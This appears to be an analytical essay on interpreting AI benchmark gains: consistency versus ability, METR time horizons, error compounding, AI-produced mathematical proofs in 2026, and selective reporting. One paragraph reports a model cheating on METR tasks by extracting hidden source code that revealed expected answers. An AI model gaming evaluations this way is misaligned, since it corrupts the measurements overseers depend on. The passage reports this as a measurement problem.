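The smaller lead on best ideas suggests that GPT-4's advantage came partly from producing fewer poor ones. Suppose people's ideas average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a model's ideas average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If only the best of every three ideas counts, people average 0.85 and the model 1.42, so the model's lead falls from 1 to 0.57. If the model's ideas varied as much as people's, the lead would stay at 1.

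However, consistency doesn't explain the whole advantage, since a lead remained. The study also can't show how well the model could do at its best, and newer models may do better.

Comparisons of written summaries have a similar weakness. Cunningham cites a study by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. The researchers had trained the model on people's ratings of summaries, but it isn't clear that the human writers were trying to satisfy the same criteria. People may have preferred the model's summaries partly because its training had matched them more closely to what raters wanted.

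### Scoring ability beyond the best people

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that in many fields we couldn't recognise a system far better than the top humans. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves, and their grades would have tracked its strength for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have stopped being a reliable measure, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. Researchers avoided the problem by having programs play one another, but most fields have no such contest.

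Manheim gives medical scans as one example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show an early cancer. Radiologists spot 80 of these, and their judgments become the answer key. A model spots the same 80 and another 15, with no false alarms.

| | Agreement with the radiologists' key | Correct after later follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 100% | 98% |
| Model | 98.5% | 99.5% |

The key counts the model's 15 discoveries as errors. Follow-up would correct this, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check. A model's treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because doctors would probably refuse to prescribe a drug they considered unsuitable, and nobody would learn whether it worked.

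Manheim accepts that ability beyond that of the best people can be measured when systems can compete, people can check a proof, or later events show who was right. These conditions cover many cases. Even the treatment example is measurable in principle, since a clinical trial could compare patients' outcomes if doctors judged the risk acceptable. Manheim's argument is therefore strongest in fields where outcomes are slow or expensive to observe, or where expert opinion is the only standard.

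Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* suggests some other ways to measure such systems. One is to have an AI write an exam that experts can't pass even with other tools, but whose answers they can verify once they see them. A commenter objects that problems with known answers can be easy to write but hard to solve. For example, a computer can instantly scramble a message with a hash function, and recovering the message may be practically impossible, so writing such an exam wouldn't take much intelligence. The proposal also works only where people can check the answers, so it doesn't solve the problem of expert opinion.

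### What a point is worth

A higher score usually means a better model, but it doesn't show how much better. Suppose one model can answer only easy questions, a second can also answer medium ones, and a third can answer everything. Two tests of 100 questions could rate them like this:

| Model can answer | 60 easy, 30 medium, 10 hard | 10 easy, 30 medium, 60 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60% | 10% |
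| Easy and medium questions | 90% | 40% |
| All questions | 100% | 100% |

After the second model, progress seems to slow down on the first test and speed up on the second. Both tests rank the same models correctly, so the apparent change of pace comes entirely from the mix of questions. A point earned by making fewer slips also counts as much as a point for a problem that no person in the comparison could solve.

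One reply is to estimate ability and difficulty together from many models' results. A simple version, from the study of human exams, assumes that a model with ability $C$ answers a question of difficulty $D$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-D)}}.$$

On this scale, a model that goes from 50% to 73% on questions of a given difficulty gains one unit of ability, and so does a model that goes from 73% to 88%. But these steps are equal only because of the curve the researchers chose. Another curve might fit the results about as well and keep the models in the same order, but change the distances between them.

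Canary Institute converts scores to an IQ scale based on how many people could match them. It estimates that about one American in 8 million gets full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, which would correspond to an IQ of 177. AI systems got full marks in July 2026. The conversion only restates a ranking, because IQ scores are spaced to fit a bell curve. It also counts only people who entered and succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who could have done so with the same training.

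A more modest reply is to give up on a general scale and report quantities that have their own units, such as the odds of winning a game, accidents per mile or the cost of a finished job. Each of these units is the same size anywhere on its scale, but it measures performance at one task, not general ability. The length of the tasks a model can complete is another such quantity, and it depends heavily on how often the model makes small mistakes.

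## Long tasks and the compounding of small errors

A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step can finish much longer tasks. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, any mistake ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model then completes the task with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the length it can manage at that rate:

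$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When the per-step success rate $p$ is close to 1, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice on a test of 100 single steps, but it makes the tasks the model can complete half the time ten times longer.

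Whether this counts as noise reduction depends on the kind of mistake. If the 1% of wrong steps are random slips, doing each step three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to 0.03% and raises the length from 69 steps to about 2,300. If the model instead always fails on a certain kind of step, and one step in 100 is of that kind, voting doesn't help and the length stays at 69. As with single questions, repeating the same tasks shows which case applies.

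### When the model already has the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long models can carry out a simple procedure when they don't have to plan it or rely on their own knowledge. The researchers gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

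All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, its average accuracy was about 95.5% per step or less, so it must have become less accurate as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. Each error made later ones more likely, so the errors weren't independent.

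Larger models lasted for many more turns, and combining several outputs from a smaller model didn't reproduce this gain. This suggests that many of the smaller models' errors recur across attempts, even on a task that requires only lookup and addition.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in the text, or that removing their earlier reasoning from the conversation helped. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason.

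In a final test, models received all the words at once, and the researchers searched for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an 18-fold difference in length.

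Reasoning models can still be less accurate on the same step when the task is longer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two open reasoning models. Each experiment doubled the number of steps and scored only the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on these steps fell every time. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt.

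### METR's time horizon

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this works. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Some tasks have no reliable times, and METR relies on estimates for those. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success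 rate. Zhao writes the curve as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $S(t)$ to 80% gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. This is a quarter of $h$ if $\beta$ is 1, and about a tenth if $\beta$ is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents are usually several times faster. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Such tasks require planning and knowledge, which Sinha and colleagues' task deliberately left out.

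Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is calculated from them.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10% |
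| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 18% |

METR added much longer tasks and published newer results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months.

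### How precise the figures are

METR doesn't treat these numbers as exact. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's writer had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally either. There are few very long tasks, and METR more often has to guess how long they take people. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite behind the table take 16 hours or more. The newer suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are estimates.

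Cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Metavert puts the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

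The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the compounding argument to METR's data. Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Its chance of success is then

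$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

so $h$ is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, whatever the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR later revised these horizons to about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 36%. But the ratios for all six newer models in the table are well below 32%.

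A low ratio means that success declines more gradually with task length than it would if the failure rate were constant. One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. In a 2026 analysis, Hamilton fitted curves that allow the failure rate to change and found that it fell for both people and AI models. Zhao reports that Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate and concluded that failure rates decline during a task.

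However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look the same, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 50 hours on the rest. Its failure rate never changes within a task, but its 50% horizon is 4.2 hours and its 80% horizon is 43 minutes, a ratio of 17%, which is the same as for Opus 4.5.

Zhao proves that this is a general problem. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for all six models, METR's fitted curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks whose failure rates were constant within each task but differed between tasks, an analysis like Hamilton's wrongly indicated a steep decline.

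Flawed tasks also lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible at any length and the failure rate on the others is constant, the ratio is 20%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI and Google is only minutes long, far below estimates based on METR's tasks. If 19% of the work that employees assign were impossible for the agent at any length, and its failure rate on the rest were constant, its 80% horizon would be 18 times shorter than if all the work were possible. A very short 80% horizon may therefore be due more to a minority of impossible tasks than to errors on ordinary ones.

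Some of the data don't fit simple compounding. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that succeeded on 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones.

### Repeated runs of the same task

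Running an agent several times on each task makes it possible to measure consistency separately from accuracy. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of them. Most of the variation therefore came from differences between tasks rather than luck.

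The same pattern holds across models. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the expected figure would be about 60%.

If GPT-5 had always succeeded on the tasks where its results were mixed, its success rate at this length would have risen, by a rough estimate, from about 50% to 67%. On METR's curve, that would make its horizon about twice as long if $\beta$ is 1, or three times as long if $\beta$ is 0.6. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is roughly a 40-hour working week, more than 17 times GPT-5's. Consistency on whole tasks would therefore explain one or two of the four doublings in horizon between the two models, though this comparison is approximate because the task suite changed.

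But this estimate may understate the role of slips. An agent that is 99% accurate per step completes a 300-step task about 5% of the time, so it will usually fail all six runs even though every failure is a random slip. Researchers would need many more runs, or a record of what went wrong at each step, to tell these failures from a lack of ability.

Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured a stricter horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds in all four of its runs half the time. On average across models, it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate were constant throughout each task, it would be four times shorter, because four successes on a task are as likely as one success on a task four times as long. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is the same at every length.

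In Zhao's model, the smaller gap implies that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Hamilton's curves suggested. But this reading assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. That assumption can fail, since the same steps became harder in longer tasks in Zhao's own experiments. So the gap could also mean that longer tasks contain harder steps.

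### Slips and repairs

The simplest argument that longer horizons reflect greater reliability is that horizons at different success rates have grown at nearly the same rate. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord points out that a single failure rate that halves every seven months would produce both trends. Hägele and colleagues also found that inconsistency grows with the length of reasoning, which suggests that long tasks have much noise to remove.

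However, Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth to a better ability to adapt to mistakes, as well as to reliability, logical reasoning and tool use. METR's measure counts a run as a success if the agent makes a mistake and then fixes it. If an agent slips on a fraction $e$ of steps and repairs a fraction $r$ of those slips, its failure rate per step is

$$e(1-r).$$

An agent that slips on 1% of steps and repairs none of its slips completes a 69-step task half the time. It would complete a 693-step task equally often if it made a tenth as many slips per step, or if it made just as many but repaired 90% of them. The final success rate is the same in both cases.

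Repairing mistakes is a distinct skill, because the agent has to recognise that something is wrong. A programming agent that runs tests and tries again when they fail is using a verifier within a single attempt. If it writes a correct function 20% of the time, and the tests reliably catch the failures, ten tries give it an 89% chance of getting past that step. It is no better at writing the function, but it can now complete projects it would almost never complete without retrying. As with any verifier, this can also overcome a systematic error if the agent sometimes produces the right answer.

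*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that asking models to reconsider can also spoil correct answers, and recommends recording both the repaired errors and the spoiled answers. In the example above, an agent that repairs 90% of its slips but spoils 1% of its correct steps has a failure rate of 1.09%, slightly higher than if it had never checked its work.

People may have an advantage on long tasks partly because they correct their earlier mistakes. In METR's original data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their failure rate were constant over the course of a task, they would succeed on 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic slip; the correct figure makes the contrast stronger.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but adds that mixing people of different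 ability would produce a similar pattern.

Models that make fewer slips and repair them better may still fall short on work that depends on judgment. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

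## Results that no human had reached

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Majority voting can't explain a result like this, because a vote returns an answer that some source already gave, and nobody had given a proof. Skill selection can't explain it either, since no expert knew the answer. The proof therefore shows a new capability relative to all the people whose work the model learned from.

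That reasoning applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but not to the judgment that it is true. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a model that imitated them would have called it true without being able to prove it. It would also have called many false conjectures true, because mathematicians usually conjecture what they expect to hold.

A new proof from a model could have several explanations. It might combine methods that different people had published. The model might have made thousands of attempts, with a proof checker picking out the one that worked. A mathematician might have supplied the main idea. Or somebody might have solved the problem years ago without anyone noticing. From January 2024 to August 2025, a website that tracks the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős marked 111 of them as solved, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of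 the solutions were already years old.

Noise reduction can also help produce a new proof, because small slips compound over many steps. People may be able to do every step of a proof and still be unlikely to complete them all without a mistake.

### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, and its favourite wrong answer comes up 5% of the time.

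| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one right answer | Expected right answers | Expected copies of the favourite wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 | 500 |

With a verifier, 10,000 attempts are almost certainly enough to find the right answer. A vote over the same attempts would discard it, because it would get about 10 votes against 500 for a wrong answer. Voting isn't possible with complete proofs, since no two have the same text.

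The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts by agents that read one another's work aren't, and a bad idea can spread among those agents as easily as a good one. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has some chance of success. If the model lacks something the proof requires, more attempts don't help.

### About 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions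 to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions therefore number about 234, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

The model can still make many attempts in response to one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average compute per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert to very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If exploring an idea takes 10,000 tokens, the model could have explored between 100 and 2,000 ideas per problem. The average covers only the results OpenAI published. If the model also spent three hours on each failure, it spent about 32 hours for every problem on which it made progress.

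People seem to have contributed little beyond choosing the problems and writing the prompts. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

OpenAI checked many of the proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, explains that Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for positive whole numbers and $n \geq 3$. A careless Lean version might let the numbers be zero, which would make the theorem false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean would reject any proof of that version. But a different mistake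 could make the statement too easy to prove, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

In about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, Xena adds, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, comes with a Lean proof of one of its corollaries. The Lean proof for OpenAI's December counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also covers less than the accompanying papers claim, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains. It covers one space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers argue that there are infinitely many such spaces.

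Without Lean, errors are easier to miss. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a single sign error that affected three papers, none of which had Lean code. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

### Known methods in new combinations

One paper in the October release proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial ones have real part 1/2. Before this, nobody could rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. Leech and colleagues note that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing comparison methods compatible, though it also proves a new sieve (a tool for counting primes by elimination). But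 they also quote the mathematician Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full hypothesis.

Roman Sauer found something similar in two other solutions. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes a favourite trick that had appeared in a paper with Sabine Braun. The trick replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it on two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart".

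These results look like cases of skill generalization, in which known parts are combined in a new way. Finding a useful combination is still hard. If mathematicians have published 10,000 techniques, there are about 50 million pairs and 170 billion sets of three. A model that finds a useful combination within a few thousand tries must be very good at judging which techniques fit a problem.

Some solutions differ more from what people had been trying. Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. It had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions with the required kind of formula. The model's 62-page solution works without such a definition.

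A model can also produce a technique that is new enough for people to learn from. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture. They could have done so earlier if they had known the technique or seen that it would help.

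### Navier–Stokes, Riemann and the Jacobian conjecture

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took much more work than most of the October results. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The Lean verification took 17 hours, according to *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026), while a single textbook page historically took 40.

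How much people contributed to this result is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. People supplied the method and the agents carried it out if Buckmaster is right, but the agents may have found the method themselves if OpenAI is right. The Lean check can't settle this, because it tests whether the proof is correct, not where the method came from.

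A person clearly helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the approach taken by Anthropic's model Claude until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. Because this was one guided project, there is no natural way to count separate attempts.

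People without such a model had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so Alpöge and Claude together clearly had a new capability. Measuring Claude's own contribution would require running it on the problem without Alpöge or with a less expert guide.

A polynomial map uses polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian conjecture states that such a map can be undone by another polynomial map if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions on 19 July 2026 and said that Claude Fable 5 had been used to discover it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao judged the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

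A computer can verify a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different points land in the same place, so the map can't be undone. But three cubic polynomials in three variables have 60 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $4 \times 10^{28}$ maps to try, which would take over a trillion years at a billion per second. So even if the model made many thousands of attempts, a verifier could have done only a tiny part of narrowing down the possibilities.

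### Successes without the failures

Most announcements of AI results in mathematics leave out the failures. Suppose one laboratory tries 1,000 problems with a 1% chance of solving each, and another tries 20 with a 50% chance of solving each. Each laboratory can expect to announce ten solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". Their other concerns are undisclosed costs, unclear human help and solutions that may already have been in the literature.

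In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each for less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. According to a blog rumour quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), it tried about 500, which would be a success rate of 2%. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from another OpenAI announcement, and the October release implies 9% if partial progress counts. The differences don't measure changes in ability, because OpenAI chose different problems each time.

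The raw number of solved problems is also a poor measure of progress. Tao (2026) observes that anyone can generate open problems, for instance by asking for an extremely distant digit of pi, and that most of them aren't worth attention. Some problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. A solution to one of these still counts as a result that no human had reached, but it is much weaker evidence about what humans could reach with some effort.

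One remedy is to choose the problems by a rule that doesn't depend on which ones AI has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. That pace is 16 times the earlier record of four in a year. Many mathematicians had worked on these problems, and the list includes those that are still open, so neither obscure problems nor hidden failures can explain the count.

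djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A search has an obvious advantage there, since a computer can often check a candidate in seconds. Among the top 300 problems, however, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The October release is similar, with counterexamples for 78 of its 372 problems, or 21%.

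This is evidence against the simplest form of search, in which a program generates objects and tests them. It is weaker evidence against search in general, because Lean can check proofs too. The count also includes results that people reached with heavy AI assistance, so it measures what mathematicians and models achieved together.

### Whether a newer model has a better chance per attempt

When a newer model solves a problem that an older one failed to solve, the newer one may be no better at it and may simply have had more attempts. Suppose both have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt. If a company runs the older model 100 times, there is about a 90% chance that all the attempts fail. If it runs the newer model 10,000 times, at least one success is almost certain.

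To show that the chance of success itself has risen, researchers would have to run both models many times on the same problems, with the same prompts, tools and computation limits and no human help, and report every failure. A handful of attempts wouldn't be enough to distinguish a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt from one with a 1% chance, because both would probably fail every time. With 300 attempts each, the first would fail every time in 74% of such tests, and the second in only 5%.

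The problems must also be new to both models. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?* repeats an unconfirmed claim that a model solved the unit distance problem in about 48% of single attempts. The comparison needs figures like this, but a model trained on text from after May 2026 could have read the solution. One can avoid this problem by giving the newer model's search budget to the older model, whose training ended before anyone published the answer. If the older model succeeds, the larger search is enough to explain the result.

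Adamczewski and Bloom come close to this design. They gave five models the same 68 Erdős problems, all open as of August 2026, with $300 for each problem and no human help. The models had to write their solutions in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. With so few successes, the ranking is uncertain. If Astra and one of the others were equally good, Astra would still get both successes a quarter of the time. A fixed dollar budget also gives a cheaper model more attempts, so the test measures success per dollar more than success per attempt.

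Models score higher on problems that people have solved but not yet published, so these problems provide more information. In October, the First Proof project tested five systems on ten such problems, under the protocol in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Each system got one attempt at each problem, and about 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems for $36. OpenAI's model in the previous round had solved two fewer. But the two rounds used different problems, and if the true success rate had been 60% in both, a gain of two or more would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

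The same test shows how extra computation can raise a score. ProofCouncil, a system built by an academic team, uses Astra and several other models. It solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, about 52 times the cost of Astra alone. ProofCouncil is mostly a more expensive way of using existing models, though someone who saw only the scores of seven and nine might take it for a more capable model.

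Selective reporting matters much less when the question is whether AI can produce new mathematics at all, because one correct proof of a famous conjecture is enough to show that it can, however many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the results up to July 2026 as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions.

### Why other fields may differ

In mathematics, the best attempt matters most. As djbinder notes, a theorem stays proved, so a model that fails 999 times and succeeds once has made a permanent contribution. A surgeon or driver with the same record would be useless, because in their work the average attempt matters. Results like the Jacobian counterexample are weak evidence of how good a model's average attempt is.

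Answers are also unusually easy to check in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed answer. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody knew of such a grid when Epoch AI chose the problem, but a program can check a proposed one almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

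A model might instead propose drugs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. If a trial costs $1 million, a company would need 693 trials, or about $700 million, for an even chance of finding a drug that works. If a cheaper laboratory test passed every drug that works and 1% of those that don't, only about 9% of the drugs it passed would work. By contrast, essentially every proof Lean accepts is right if the statement is written correctly.

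Even mathematical proofs are harder to check without a program. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at ten First Proof problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says the company first thought its proof for the second problem was probably correct, then concluded from expert commentary that it was wrong. Fields that rely on expert judgment will have more errors of this kind, and a large search adds to them because it produces more mistakes that are convincing enough for experts to accept.

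Easy checking also helps during training, since reinforcement learning can automatically reward a model for each correct proof. Some of the recent progress in mathematics may therefore come from an advantage that biology and politics lack. The results may still help other fields indirectly. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that people who understood the new ideas in them would find some.

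## How these gains are read as evidence about superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Many people take each new score above a human baseline as a sign that such a system is closer. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models outscore people on a benchmark.
2. The gain reflects ability.
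3. Ability of that kind keeps growing past the level of the best people.
4. So superintelligence is nearer.

The first premise fails if the human baseline is weak or the answer key is wrong, but noise reduction doesn't affect it. The second premise also remains true in an ordinary sense, since a model that makes fewer random errors is better at the task. Noise reduction undermines the third premise, because a model that is already perfectly consistent can't gain more from consistency. The example model in the first section scored 46% with one attempt per question and 60% with a vote over many. A forecaster who saw scores of 46%, 53% and 59% in successive years might predict about 65% next, but if the gains came only from noise reduction, the score would stop at 60%.

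If "ability" in the second premise means solving problems that the model's sources couldn't, noise reduction undermines that premise as well. The premise is easy to accept if "ability" includes reliability, but the third premise requires the narrower meaning. The argument can seem stronger than it is because the word changes meaning between the two premises.

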